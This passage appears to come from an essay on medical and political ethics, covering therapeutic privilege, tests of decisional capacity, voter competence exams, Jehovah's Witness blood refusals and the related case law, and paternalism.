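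Suppose a ministry learns that its popular housing law will raise rents, and hides the forecast until after an election because the public would react badly. If reacting badly means voting against the law, the ministry has the same reason for silence as McLellan. Doctors may not use therapeutic privilege to prevent a refusal, and the same bar applies here. The forecast matters to voters because it could change their votes, so officials cannot use that possibility as a reason to hide it. Other limits on the privilege also carry over, so officials who want secrecy could have to produce evidence of serious harm, record their reasons and set a date for disclosure.

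A failing bank is a harder case. If officials announce that it is in trouble, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and bring it down, much as warning a patient about a symptom can bring it on (the nocebo effect). The harm comes through depositors' choices, and in medicine that would rule out secrecy. But a patient who refuses treatment mainly risks her own health, while depositors who withdraw first leave less for everyone else. This may justify briefly delaying the announcement while officials arrange a rescue. Votes also affect other people, but the electorate has authority over the law it is voting on, whereas a depositor has no authority over other people's savings.

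Some features of the medical rule have no political equivalent because officials do not care for individual patients. A doctor can judge how one person is likely to take bad news, watch her afterwards and tell her more when she is ready. An official speaks to millions of people, and news that devastates one person may help another to prepare. A majority also cannot decline the information on behalf of everyone else. But officials can publish a forecast and let each citizen decide whether to read it, which also respects those who would rather not know.

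Governments do not owe citizens everything that doctors owe patients. Eyal observes that hardly anyone expects a government to explain the risks of a health campaign in detail, or to get everyone's consent to a new traffic rule. But leaving out routine details is different from hiding a fact to keep it from changing people's votes.

*McCulloch* points to a form of control that is harder to notice. An adviser, human or AI, that considered ten housing policies but presented only four could decide much of the outcome without concealing anything about those four. A patient can take a short list of treatments to another doctor. But if ministers, opposition parties and newspapers all relied on the same AI system, citizens would have nowhere to get a second opinion on the six policies it left out.

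## Tests of the capacity to decide, and whether voters could be tested

Full disclosure does not help a patient who cannot take in what her doctor tells her. If she lacks decisional capacity, someone else decides about her treatment, so whoever assesses her capacity also determines whether her refusal counts. A doctor who may not overrule a competent patient could still get around her refusal by finding her incompetent. Many rules about capacity tests exist to prevent this. Some critics of democracy want to test voters too, and those tests would need similar rules.

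### A capacity assessment step by step

*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) begins with the case of a 75-year-old woman with diabetes, poor circulation and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. Surgeons recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, because she feels her life has been long enough and does not want to lose a leg before it ends. Her doctor of fifteen years has noticed growing confusion since last year and thinks she may now be depressed.

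The examiner first makes sure that the patient has heard the relevant facts, if necessary by having a doctor explain them again. The interview then covers four abilities.

To find out whether a patient can express a choice, the examiner asks whether she has made a decision about the recommendation and, if so, what it is. She need not answer aloud, but she may lack capacity if her illness makes her keep reversing her answer.

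The examiner tests her understanding by asking her to explain in her own words what is wrong with her foot, what the surgeons propose, and the risks and benefits of the operation, any alternatives and doing nothing.

Appreciation means recognising that these facts apply to her. One suggested question is "What do you believe will happen if you are not treated?" If she can explain that untreated gangrene kills people but insists that her own black foot is only bruised, she understands the information without appreciating it. Delusions and extreme denial are the most common causes of this failure.

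Finally, the examiner asks how she reached her decision and what makes one option better than another. She might answer that she would rather die soon with both legs than live longer with one. This answer counts as reasoning even if the examiner would choose differently.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment turns these questions into a structured interview about the patient's own illness and options. It takes an experienced examiner about twenty minutes and gives a score for each ability, but it has no pass mark, so the examiner must combine the scores with other evidence. In *The MacCAT-T* (1997), Grisso, Appelbaum (who receives fees from the tool's sale) and Hill-Fotouhi compared 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or a related disorder with 40 similar people without mental illness. As a group, the patients did worse on understanding and reasoning,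 but many did as well as the comparison group, so a diagnosis alone does not show incapacity.

### Unwise decisions

English law uses a similar list. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The law presumes she has capacity, and anyone who says otherwise must prove it on the balance of probabilities. They must also have taken all practicable steps to help her decide, such as using simpler language or pictures.

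The Act adds that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Without this rule, an assessor could argue that the woman must be confused because no sensible person would choose death over an amputation. The right to refuse would then protect only refusals that doctors thought sensible. In C's case, the Court of Protection quoted another judge's warning not to let "the tail of welfare" wag "the dog of capacity", meaning that concern for a patient's welfare should not determine whether she is found able to decide.

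An odd decision can still be a reason to question someone's capacity, and doctors are more likely to do so when the decision is more dangerous. Less than a year before her overdose, C had breast cancer and refused medication because "it made her fat". Nobody seems to have questioned her capacity then, but her doctors did when she refused dialysis. She had recently tried to kill herself, which gave them new grounds for doubt, but the likely result of her refusal was also much worse.

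### How often patients lack capacity

Many hospital patients would fail a test of capacity. Raymont, Bingley and colleagues, in *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors*, studied 302 consecutive patients admitted with acute medical illnesses. They counted 72 as lacking capacity without an interview, because they were unconscious, severely cognitively impaired or unable to express a choice. Another 71 refused to take part or could not speak English. Of the 159 patients interviewed, 31 per cent lacked capacity. The researchers estimated that at least 40 per cent of the whole group lacked capacity, even if all 71 missing patients had it. The medical teams recognised only 12 of 50 patients who lacked capacity.

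Later reviews also found that incapacity was common. Sessums and Zembrzuska (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, found incapacity in 26 per cent of medical inpatients, compared with 2.8 per cent of healthy older people. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, found it in 34 per cent of patients in medical settings and 45 per cent in psychiatric ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

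According to Sessums and Zembrzuska, clinicians recognise incapacity in 42 per cent of patients who lack capacity. The same figures imply that they wrongly judge only about 5 per cent of capable patients to be incapable. If 260 of 1,000 inpatients lack capacity, clinicians would identify about 109 of them, miss 151, and wrongly find about 39 of the other 740 incapable.

Doctors miss some patients who lack capacity, probably in part because they see no reason to test patients who agree with them. In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan imagines Jack, a man with cancer who chooses chemotherapy but is too cognitively impaired to understand how much longer it might let him live or appreciate how much he would suffer. His consent is no more valid than an incapable patient's refusal, but busy staff could easily accept it. If doctors test only the patients who refuse treatment, they are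 mainly checking whether patients disagree with them.

Many doctors have also had little training in assessing capacity. Cartwright, Indranoi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 trainee doctors in the United States for *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* and found that 58 per cent assessed capacity at least weekly and 44 per cent had never been trained to do so.

Assessors can disagree about the same patient. In one study that Appelbaum describes, five doctors watched videotaped assessments and agreed no more often than chance would predict. Their kappa score was 0.14, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Giving doctors specific legal criteria raised the score to 0.46. Agreement is higher still with structured interviews. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed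 several studies of the MacArthur tool that reported kappa, all of which found 0.85 or higher.

But assessors who agree on a patient's scores may still disagree about how low a score has to be to show incapacity. Marcó-García and colleagues cite a sample of 215 psychiatric inpatients in which only four were totally incapable according to their MacArthur scores, but about 75 lacked capacity under Irish legal criteria. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* describes a similar disagreement among 223 doctors in Japan, Britain and the United States who considered the same case. Of these doctors, 69 thought the patient lacked capacity, and most of the others thought her capacity was reduced but sufficient.

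### The sliding scale

Appelbaum thinks the threshold should follow a sliding scale, on which patients must perform better on the test when their decisions could have worse consequences. The woman with gangrene would have to do relatively well on all four abilities, because without the operation she will probably die. She could refuse a mild painkiller with a weaker performance. Appelbaum argues that the threshold should reflect society's balance between respecting patients' choices and protecting them from bad ones. He notes that a US presidential commission endorsed the sliding scale, and that many experts think courts use it in practice.

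One defence of the scale is that assessors are uncertain. Let *p* be the probability that a patient lacks capacity, *H* the harm of honouring her refusal if she does, and *W* the harm of overriding it if she does not. Overriding her causes less expected harm if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*).

If wrongly overriding a patient's refusal is as bad as wrongly honouring it, the assessor should override it only when the patient is more likely than not to lack capacity. If wrongly honouring it is nine times as bad, a probability of incapacity just above 10 per cent is enough.

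An assessor who followed this rule could therefore override someone who was 85 per cent likely to have capacity. The Mental Capacity Act does not allow this, because it requires proof on the balance of probabilities whatever the stakes. *H* depends on how bad the assessor thinks it would be for the patient to get her way, so the assessor's opinion of the decision helps to determine whether she may make it. Oddly, the scale also means that the woman might have enough capacity to agree to the amputation but not enough to refuse it, because agreeing is safer.

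### Whether medicine should abandon the concept

In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, Fogal and Schwan use the sliding scale to argue against the concept of capacity itself. They imagine two 40-year-old patients, Hansel and Gretel, who both have a history of moderate paranoia and mania. Each has an infected toe that doctors want to amputate, and both refuse, partly because paranoia makes them distrust the doctors. They understand, appreciate and reason about their situations equally well. But Hansel has other illnesses, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat Gretel if she developed it.

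Fogal and Schwan think that doctors should override Hansel's refusal and accept Gretel's. The sliding scale gives this result by classifying him as incapable and her as capable. They object that a decision's autonomy depends on the person's abilities and commitments, and Hansel's are no weaker than Gretel's. The stakes can matter indirectly, as with a poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bet is high. They argue that the real reason to override Hansel is to save his life, which is paternalism, and that a finding of incapacity hides this. They conclude that a finding of incapacity cannot justify taking a decision away from a patient, because it already includes the judgement that someone else should decide.

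One proposal is to use a validated measure of how autonomous a decision is, without regard to risk. Doctors would then openly weigh the score against the harm of the refusal and other factors. A decision that scored above a level most adults could reach would stand whatever the consequences.

This would be more honest, and Hansel could more easily challenge an open argument that his life matters more than his refusal. But it would also officially permit doctors to override patients of borderline capacity for their own good. Fogal and Schwan reply that the present system already fails to protect autonomy, and cite a study in which experienced assessors were clearly influenced by the risks of a patient's choice. The other remedy is to keep the concept of capacity but drop the sliding scale. Doctors would then have to treat Hansel and Gretel alike, which is less of a drawback for anyone who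 doubts that doctors should amputate Hansel's toe against his will.

Disability-rights advocates have a different objection, that failing a test allows someone else to decide. A 2006 United Nations convention describes disability as the result of impairments interacting with barriers in people's surroundings. On this view, a woman who cannot follow a surgeon's explanation may need a clearer explanation or a trusted friend beside her, rather than someone to decide for her. Marcó-García and colleagues report that Spain has replaced verdicts of incapacity in its law with support from helpers, who assist a person without substituting their will for hers. England and Wales have kept a test of capacity.

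Support and time can greatly improve a patient's capacity to decide. Appelbaum recommends bringing in a trusted confidant if fear prevents a patient from taking in information, and treating causes of incapacity such as fever before looking for a substitute decision-maker. In one psychiatric study, the proportion of patients who lacked capacity fell from 24.3 per cent at admission to 5.4 per cent at follow-up. But support cannot reveal what an unconscious patient wants, and a helper who interprets a confused man's gestures may in effect be deciding for him.

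### From patients to voters

Many democracies already require voters to have a minimal capacity to decide. Munn, in *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, says the usual standard is that voters understand the nature and significance of voting and can choose between options. Munn cites a 2005 article by Appelbaum, Richard Bonnie and Jason Karlawish on the capacity of people with Alzheimer's disease to vote. Australian law similarly excludes people "of unsound mind" who cannot understand the nature and significance of enrolling and voting.

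Someone with mild dementia could presumably meet this standard by explaining that people vote to choose a government, and then picking a candidate. Munn sees a parallel with medicine, but the voting standard is lower, because a voter need not know what any of the candidates would do, whereas a patient has to understand what each option would mean for her.

Jason Brennan, who argues that citizens have a right not to be governed by an incompetent electorate, would demand more. He believes that most of his fellow citizens are incompetent to vote, but says he need not defend a precise theory of competence. Munn objects that Brennan therefore never specifies the standard they fail. This is a serious gap, because nobody can write an exam, or estimate how many people would fail it, without knowing what it should measure.

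A knowledge exam for voters differs from a capacity assessment. Doctors explain the disease to a patient with gangrene and then check whether she can follow the explanation, without expecting her to know about it already. An exam on economics or the constitution would test what voters had already learned. The medical equivalent would be a written exam on diseases of the blood vessels that patients had to pass before they could refuse an amputation.

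Choosing the questions would be difficult. A question about which party holds a majority is easy to mark, but someone could answer many like it correctly and still misjudge a tax law. Marking answers about whether policies are good would depend more on the examiners' own values. Brennan cites research on how voters depart from economic rationality, and Munn replies that a competent voter may reasonably accept some economic cost for social justice or the climate. An examiner who failed such a voter would be treating an unwise vote as proof of incompetence, a mistake the Mental Capacity Act forbids doctors to make with patients.

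Munn points out that passing an exam would show only that someone is able to vote competently, which doesn't mean they will. Brennan himself says it is rational for most people to remain ignorant about politics, because learning takes effort and one vote is unlikely to change the result. Munn thinks it is wrong to punish people for this. Supporters of an exam can answer that it would give people a reason to study, but people who don't care enough about their vote to follow the news may not study to keep it.

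### The errors of a good exam

Suppose that 10 per cent of a million voters are incompetent, and that an exam correctly classifies 90 per cent of competent and 90 per cent of incompetent voters.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 810,000 | 90,000 | 900,000 |
| Incompetent | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| All voters | 820,000 | 180,000 | 1,000,000 |

The exam reduces the proportion of incompetent voters from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, but half of the people it excludes are competent.

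An accuracy of 90 per cent is not a pessimistic assumption. Sessums and Zembrzuska judged the Aid to Capacity Evaluation the best instrument available to doctors, and their figures imply that it identifies about 81 per cent of incapable patients and correctly clears about 90 per cent of capable ones. Researchers could compare that instrument with an accepted reference assessment, but there is no accepted way to identify a competent voter.

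The share of exclusions that are mistaken also depends on how common incompetence is. If 60 per cent of voters were incompetent, in line with Brennan's claim about "most" citizens, the same exam would rightly exclude 540,000 people and wrongly exclude 40,000. Only about 7 per cent of the exclusions would be mistakes, but 58 per cent of citizens would lose the vote and a minority would govern the rest.

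Retakes would reduce wrongful exclusions. If people lost the vote only after failing twice, and their two results were independent, wrongful exclusions in the first example would fall from 90,000 to 9,000, and rightful ones only from 90,000 to 81,000. Appelbaum similarly recommends that doctors assess a patient at least twice, if possible, before concluding that she lacks capacity. But a voter's two results would probably not be independent, since someone who failed because she reads slowly would be likely to fail again. A spoken interview might distinguish slow reading from ignorance, but a million interviews of twenty minutes each would take about 333,000 hours.

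Medicine also limits the harm from testing. Doctors explicitly test a patient's capacity only when they doubt it, and the result applies only to a particular decision. A voter exam would test everyone, and those who failed would lose their say on every issue at the election.

### Who would lose the vote

The errors might not fall evenly across social groups. Suppose that 20 per cent of the million voters belong to a minority and that 10 per cent of each group is incompetent. The exam wrongly fails 20 per cent of the competent voters in the minority but 7.5 per cent of those in the majority. That makes 36,000 wrongful exclusions in the minority and 54,000 in the majority, so the exam is still 90 per cent accurate overall. But the minority accounts for 40 per cent of the wrongful exclusions, and its share of the electorate falls from 20 per cent to just under 18 per cent, which could change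 the result of a close election. Officials could also make a test unfair on purpose, as they did with literacy tests in the American South.

A gap between groups in the results of capacity assessments is a reason to examine the test, but does not prove that it is biased. Marcó-García and colleagues found three studies that linked unemployment with incapacity among psychiatric patients, and one that linked more education with capacity. Two others found lower rates of capacity in Black patients than in white patients, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after researchers adjusted for diagnosis, substance misuse and self-harm together.

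Defenders of voter exams can make the same point. If poorer citizens know less about politics because they went to worse schools, an exam would reveal that injustice but not cause it, and the remedy would be to improve the schools. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that unequal results prove an exam is biased. Defenders can add that an uninformed vote may not help the person who casts it. But citizens who failed the exam because of poor schooling would also lose their vote, which is a means of getting better schools. The Mental Capacity Act requires anyone who decides for a patient without capacity to act in her best interests and consider her wishes, feelings and values. People who passed a voter exam would have no such duty to those who failed it.

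## Jehovah's Witnesses: adults who may refuse blood and children who may not

A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion can usually pass any test of decisional capacity. She can explain that a patient who refuses blood may bleed to death, accept that this could happen to her, and say that she refuses because God forbids transfusion. Few people outside her religion find this reason convincing. Teachers of medical ethics have therefore long used Witnesses as the standard example of a refusal that doctors must respect even when they think it disastrous. But if she refuses blood for her bleeding child, a court will order the transfusion. In 2026 the religion's leaders changed the doctrine behind both kinds of refusal.

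### The doctrine before and after 2026

Jehovah's Witnesses are a Christian movement that began in nineteenth-century America and reports 9.2 million members worldwide. Its leaders, the Governing Body, base their teaching about blood on Bible passages that tell believers to "abstain" from it. According to the Associated Press report *Jehovah’s Witnesses allow blood-derived products* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), Jews and other Christians have read these passages as rules about food, but the Witnesses extended them to transfusions.

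Applying the rule to modern medicine required fine distinctions. Members could have kidney dialysis, because the machine soon returns their blood, but they could not store their own blood before an operation. In 2000 *The Watchtower*, an official publication, stated that this practice "conflicts with God's law". On 20 March 2026 Gerrit Lösch of the Governing Body announced that the Bible does not comment on the medical use of a person's own blood, so members could decide for themselves. The Associated Press reported both statements in *Jehovah's Witnesses ease policy on transfusions*, published in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

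On 18 September the Governing Body applied the same reasoning to the four main components of other people's blood. The organisation's press release, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, describes refusing whole blood as a core teaching that has not changed.

| Treatment | Before March 2026 | Since 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | Allowed | Allowed |
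| Fractions (smaller products made from the main components) | Member decides | Member decides |
| Member's own stored blood | Forbidden | Member decides |
| Donated red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets | Forbidden | Member decides |
| Donated whole blood | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Mehta (2026) points out in *Jehovah's Witnesses just gutted their deadly blood transfusion policy* that, despite the remaining ban, a Witness may now accept nearly every transfusion a doctor is likely to offer, because hospitals give most patients only the component they need.

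Doctors can no longer infer a Witness's wishes from her religion. A clinical guide by AJWRB (2026), a group that campaigns for reform of the blood policy, advises them to ask each patient, partly because some of the Jehovah's Witnesses organisation's own material for clinicians does not yet match the new rules. Many Witnesses may still refuse red cells. Paul Gillies, the organisation's spokesman, told the Associated Press that members should pray and study the Bible before deciding, because blood in the Bible represents life.

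### Adults who refused

Bernice Brooks, a Witness in Illinois, had made it clear that she would not accept blood. A lower court respected the requirement of consent in form only, by appointing a conservator who consented on her behalf, and doctors gave her a transfusion. In *In re Brooks' Estate* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the authorisation. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) treats the case as an important statement of the principle that doctors may not override a competent adult's religious refusal just because they believe a treatment would save her life.

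Unlike Brooks, Georgette Malette could not tell her doctors what she wanted. In June 1979 a car accident left her semi-conscious and bleeding heavily, and a nurse found a card in her purse on which she had refused blood transfusions under any circumstances. Dr Shulman knew about the card but gave her blood because he thought she would die without it. She sued him, and the trial court awarded her $20,000 for mental distress. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the finding of battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission, which does not require injury.

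A card refusing blood is meant for emergencies in which its owner cannot speak. Shulman could not ask Malette whether she had changed her mind or understood how badly she was hurt, and one can argue that a doctor in that position should give the blood, because only a patient who survives can complain. But those doubts arise in every such emergency, and if they were enough to set the card aside, it would never protect anyone.

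The most important recent case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024). According to the court's legal summary, Rosa Edelmira Pindo Mulla, an Ecuadorian living in Soria, learned in 2017 that she needed surgery. She registered an advance directive, with instructions for a time when she might lack capacity, and signed a lasting power of attorney. In both, she refused blood of any kind, even if her life was in danger, but accepted all other treatment.

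In 2018 she went into her local hospital with serious internal bleeding, and doctors sent her to a hospital in Madrid. Staff there asked a duty judge what to do. Human Rights Without Frontiers' *Spain 2024* (2024) reports that the judge authorised any procedure needed to save her life without knowing who she was or exactly what she wanted, and without any concrete information about her health. Surgeons operated that day and gave her blood. She was still conscious when she reached the operating theatre, but nobody had told her about the order. The two sides disagreed about whether she was fully lucid.

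The Spanish courts rejected her complaints. In September 2024 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. It found that the decision had been made without essential information about her documented wishes (*Judgment concerning Spain*, 2024). Spain had to pay her 12,000 euros. Eight of the seventeen judges dissented, but only about the damages, according to Introvigne in *Blood Transfusions and Jehovah's Witnesses*.

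Introvigne's article goes somewhat further than the judgment itself by presenting it as a ruling that a competent adult may refuse any medical treatment. Lesseliers (2024) notes that the court found the violation on procedural grounds and treated the religious freedom complaint as part of the private life complaint. Because the procedure was defective, the judges did not have to decide whether Spain would also have violated her rights if the duty judge had read her directive and ordered the transfusion anyway. They left it to each country to decide whether advance directives are legally binding. They also accepted that the staff of both hospitals had acted out of concern for their patient.

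A procedural ruling can still protect patients well. If the duty judge had known that Pindo Mulla had refused blood twice in writing, and that she was awake and could be asked again, the order would have been much harder to justify. But a patient may gain little from having a judge read her written refusal if domestic law does not make it binding.

Law and Pluralism's *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* stresses that Pindo Mulla refused one form of treatment, not treatment in general. She was not trying to die, unlike C, the woman who refused dialysis because she no longer wanted the life it would give her. Witnesses generally want to recover, and they look for doctors who will operate without blood. Their refusals are therefore harder to explain as a judgement about their own welfare, at least in this life. They believe they have a duty to refuse blood, which a more accurate prognosis would not alter.

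### Children whose parents refuse

The leading American case on children, *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), concerned child labour rather than medicine. Sarah Prince, a Witness, took her nine-year-old niece and ward to hand out religious literature. Massachusetts convicted her under its child labour laws, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Justice Rutledge wrote that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves", but that they may not make martyrs of their children before the children are old enough to choose for themselves.

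The Witnesses had no doctrine against transfusions at the time, according to Bioethics Today, but judges later cited *Prince* repeatedly in transfusion cases. The extension was reasonable because a child denied blood during a haemorrhage is in far more danger than one handing out magazines on a street corner, and a state that may prevent the lesser harm surely has the power to prevent the greater one.

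Angelica Niebla's parents objected to transfusions when she was twelve and again when she was fifteen, and both times county social workers obtained emergency orders. In *Niebla v. County of San Diego* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the family's constitutional claims. Witnesses' beliefs are arguably among the most common reasons doctors ask courts for emergency orders to treat children, according to AusDoc's *Jehovah’s Witnesses leaders relax stance on autologous blood transfusions*.

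The Irish High Court took the same approach in June 2026, when a mother objected on religious grounds to her baby receiving a transfusion. The court heard that her views deserved the "utmost respect" but should not prevent life-saving treatment. The Irish Times' *Baby given blood transfusion despite mother’s objections on religious grounds* (2026) reported that the baby received the blood and was recovering well.

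When a woman refuses blood for herself, she is keeping other people from doing something to her body, but when she refuses it for her baby, she is deciding what happens to someone else, who has not adopted her religion and cannot object. So it is consistent to honour her belief in the first case and override it in the second. The usual defences of an adult's refusal are based on her body, her plans or her control over her own life, and none of them gives her a claim over another person's survival. Parents need power over their children because children cannot look after themselves, so it makes sense to judge how parents use that power by the children's interests.

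Doctors' greater knowledge does not give them the parents' power to decide. In these cases doctors or social workers had to go to court, and a judge decided. But the judge asks what would be best for the child, so medical evidence counts for much more than it would with an adult patient, who can refuse treatment even when it would be best for them.

Defenders of the parents can reply that a child's interests are not only medical. A girl who has grown up believing that transfusion is a grave wrong may feel violated by it, and she will go home to a family that believes the same. A court ought to take this into account, and sometimes it could change the result. If surgeons gave her a 95 per cent chance of survival with blood and 94 per cent without it, there would be a good case for leaving the decision to the family. If her chance without blood were 40 per cent, the distress would have to be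 extraordinary to outweigh the difference. A transfusion at six also gives her a better chance of living to decide for herself, as an adult, whether to be a Witness and refuse blood.

The September change should lead to fewer of these disputes, because parents may now accept red cells for a child without breaking a religious rule. In March, Mitch Melin, a former member, had complained that storing one's own blood would not help a child who needed repeated transfusions during cancer treatment. Parents who still refuse will be following their own consciences rather than a general ban, but this should make no difference in court, where the child's interests decide the matter.

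### Adolescents who refuse for themselves

The argument about power over someone else is weaker when the child is fifteen and refuses blood herself. Capacity develops gradually, and some adolescents under eighteen understand their illness, see that it could kill them and can give coherent reasons for their decision.

The Supreme Court of Canada considered the problem in *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009). A.C., a fourteen-year-old Witness, had internal bleeding caused by Crohn's disease. She had signed a refusal of blood some months earlier, and psychiatrists who examined her in hospital thought she understood her illness and the possible consequences. A judge ordered a transfusion because she was under sixteen and in danger. The Supreme Court upheld the law that allowed this, but held that judges must give a young person's views more weight the more mature she is. Justice Binnie dissented because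 he thought the state had no reason to decide for a young person who had shown she was mature enough to decide for herself.

English courts can go further. In *E & F* (2021), the Court of Appeal upheld orders that would have allowed doctors to give blood to two Witnesses, aged sixteen and seventeen, if it became necessary. English law lets people of that age consent to treatment, but a court can overrule their refusal until they turn eighteen. Some patients can therefore accept a treatment but not refuse it, which can also happen under the sliding scale of capacity.

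Some reasons support treating adolescents differently from adults. Adolescents depend on their parents for a home, so they may find it harder than adults do to disagree with their parents about religion. Many people also revise their beliefs after leaving home, and an adolescent who dies loses that chance. Overriding a seventeen-year-old's refusal also limits her liberty only temporarily, because she can refuse the next transfusion once she turns eighteen.

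These are better reasons for overriding a child of twelve than for overriding a capable girl two months short of eighteen. Her parents' influence will not disappear in those two months, and plenty of adults change their religion. If she understands the decision as well as an adult would, a judge who orders the transfusion is protecting her from her own choice, and should say so instead of finding a defect in her understanding. Binnie's position is more consistent about capacity, but it requires judges to assess maturity within hours, when a mistake could kill someone whose views were still mostly her parents'. A fixed age avoids that risk but means overruling some young people who are as competent as adults.

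### Whether the refusal was the patient's own

Critics, including former members, say the old teaching led to preventable deaths. Melin called the deaths a "senseless loss of life", and Mehta asks how many people suffered or died under the teaching. Some people who refused red cells before September 2026 did so because the Governing Body, which now leaves the decision to individual conscience, told them that God required them to refuse.

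This gives critics two arguments. One is that patients refused because of a mistake. Somebody who declined to store her own blood in 2000 had read in an official publication that storage was against God's law, and Lösch later said the Bible does not comment on it. Had she known that, she might have chosen otherwise. But people also consent to treatments on medical advice that doctors later withdraw. A woman who had her breast removed because her surgeon thought this offered the best chance of survival gave valid consent, even if later trials showed that a smaller operation would have worked as well. A patient's decision is still her own when the authority she relied on turns out to be wrong or changes its mind.

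A Witness who defers to the Governing Body about God is doing much the same as a patient who defers to her doctor about medical facts. One may well doubt that the Governing Body has any expertise about God, and religious claims are much harder to check than a surgeon's results. But if people who accept another person's judgement were not making their own choices, most patients who follow medical advice would not be making theirs either.

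The other, more serious argument concerns pressure on Witnesses to refuse blood. From 1961 a Witness who accepted a transfusion could lose her membership, according to the Institute for Religious Research, which is critical of the organisation. Melin said that members who defied the blood policy could be shunned. Patients who seek a second opinion do not normally risk losing their friends and family in this way. Expulsion can also cost a member money. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Highwood Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses (Judicial Committee) v Wall* (2018) records that a member expelled in 2014, for reasons unrelated to blood, said that Witness clients then avoided his real estate business.

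A patient who wants blood but refuses it because her husband and parents would stop speaking to her is in a very different position from one who believes that accepting it would be wrong, though both may sign the same form. Defenders of the organisation can say that any religion must be able to set conditions for membership, and that adults who join accept them. That is partly fair, but someone raised as a Witness may have had little choice about joining. Gillies now says that congregations "do not involve themselves in personal decisions" that rest with individual conscience. This applies to red cells but not to whole blood, which the organisation has not left to conscience.

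Courts do take some account of pressure. In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal upheld a decision to give blood to a woman who was not a Witness but had refused it after time alone with her mother, who was. The judges relied partly on the mother's influence, and also on the daughter's medical condition and the misleading reassurance she had received about alternatives to blood. A court can therefore disregard a refusal if somebody has overborne the patient's will. It does not ask whether the patient would have held the same beliefs if she had grown up in another family or belonged to a less demanding religion.

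There are good reasons for leaving that question alone. Nearly everyone gets some of their deepest convictions from parents, teachers or a community. If doctors could override a refusal because its origins were suspect, they would mostly investigate patients who disagreed with them, as already tends to happen with assessments of capacity. Judges would have to decide how much obedience to a church is too much, and they would probably be more tolerant of familiar churches than of unpopular ones. An error would also mean forcing a transfusion on a sincere believer who regards accepting blood as a grave sin.

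A drawback of this policy is that it also protects refusals by frightened people who would have accepted blood if they had felt free to. Doctors can make such refusals less likely without judging anyone's religion. They can see the patient without relatives or members of her congregation in the room, tell her that the rules changed in September 2026, promise confidentiality and ask whether she would accept red cells if nobody else ever found out.

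## Nudges, defaults and paternalism

A Jehovah's Witness may give a different answer about accepting red cells if her mother is in the room, so a doctor can influence her decision without forcing her, by choosing whether to ask while her mother is there. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good, whether by physical force, law, or carefully chosen words.

### The unsafe bridge

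Mill imagined a person about to walk across a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody nearby can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, because he presumably doesn't want to fall in the river. Once the man understands the danger, a soft paternalist must let him cross, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

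Joel Feinberg's rule about substantially non-voluntary conduct is a form of soft paternalism. As Arneson (1980) notes in *Mill versus Paternalism*, Feinberg would also let the state intervene temporarily to find out whether conduct is voluntary. A capacity assessment is a check of this kind. Once the judge found that C, the woman who refused dialysis, understood her situation and could weigh it, a soft paternalist had no further ground for stopping her.

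Medicine is stricter than Feinberg about the use of force. Feinberg would allow force to stop a man from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. A patient who refuses an operation because of a simple misunderstanding is much like that man, but doctors may not operate on him.

### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly argues for hard paternalism. She begins with a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. Most people would knock it out of his hand, even if they had told him what it was and he refused to believe them. Conly thinks much of the harm people do to themselves likewise results from errors in thinking, which more information often fails to correct. A smoker may know the statistics and still not vividly imagine having cancer.

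She also denies that Feinberg's line can be drawn. People are informed to different degrees and act more or less voluntarily, so there is no natural point at which interference becomes wrong. She would instead weigh the benefits of interfering against the drawbacks, including the psychological burden of being coerced. On this basis she would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions and limit personal debt. An elected government would pass these laws. She thinks everybody reasons badly, so she doesn't want one group to rule over another.

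The main reply to paternalists is that outsiders cannot reliably tell a mistake from an unusual preference. A smoker may be failing to imagine cancer, or he may enjoy smoking more than he would enjoy a few extra years. Conly says most smokers probably wish they didn't smoke, but a ban would also apply to those who are content. And if everybody reasons badly, legislators do too. Conly could answer that legislators voting on cigarettes are at least not influenced by a craving, and that a law has to treat everyone alike, so it should suit the majority.

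This is a fair defence of some laws about products, but it works less well in a hospital, where a doctor can ask the patient what she wants. One of Conly's examples, the prescription requirement for certain drugs, restricts people from taking a drug but doesn't force them to take one. A review of her book, *Against autonomy* (2014), describes her paternalism as "means-only", meaning that the government should help people reach their own goals, not choose goals for them. Forcing dialysis on C would not have qualified, because she did not want the longer life it offered.

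Conly objects to gentler methods such as nudging. She thinks nudging gives "the worst of both worlds", because it manipulates people and still leaves them free to smoke.

### How a nudge works

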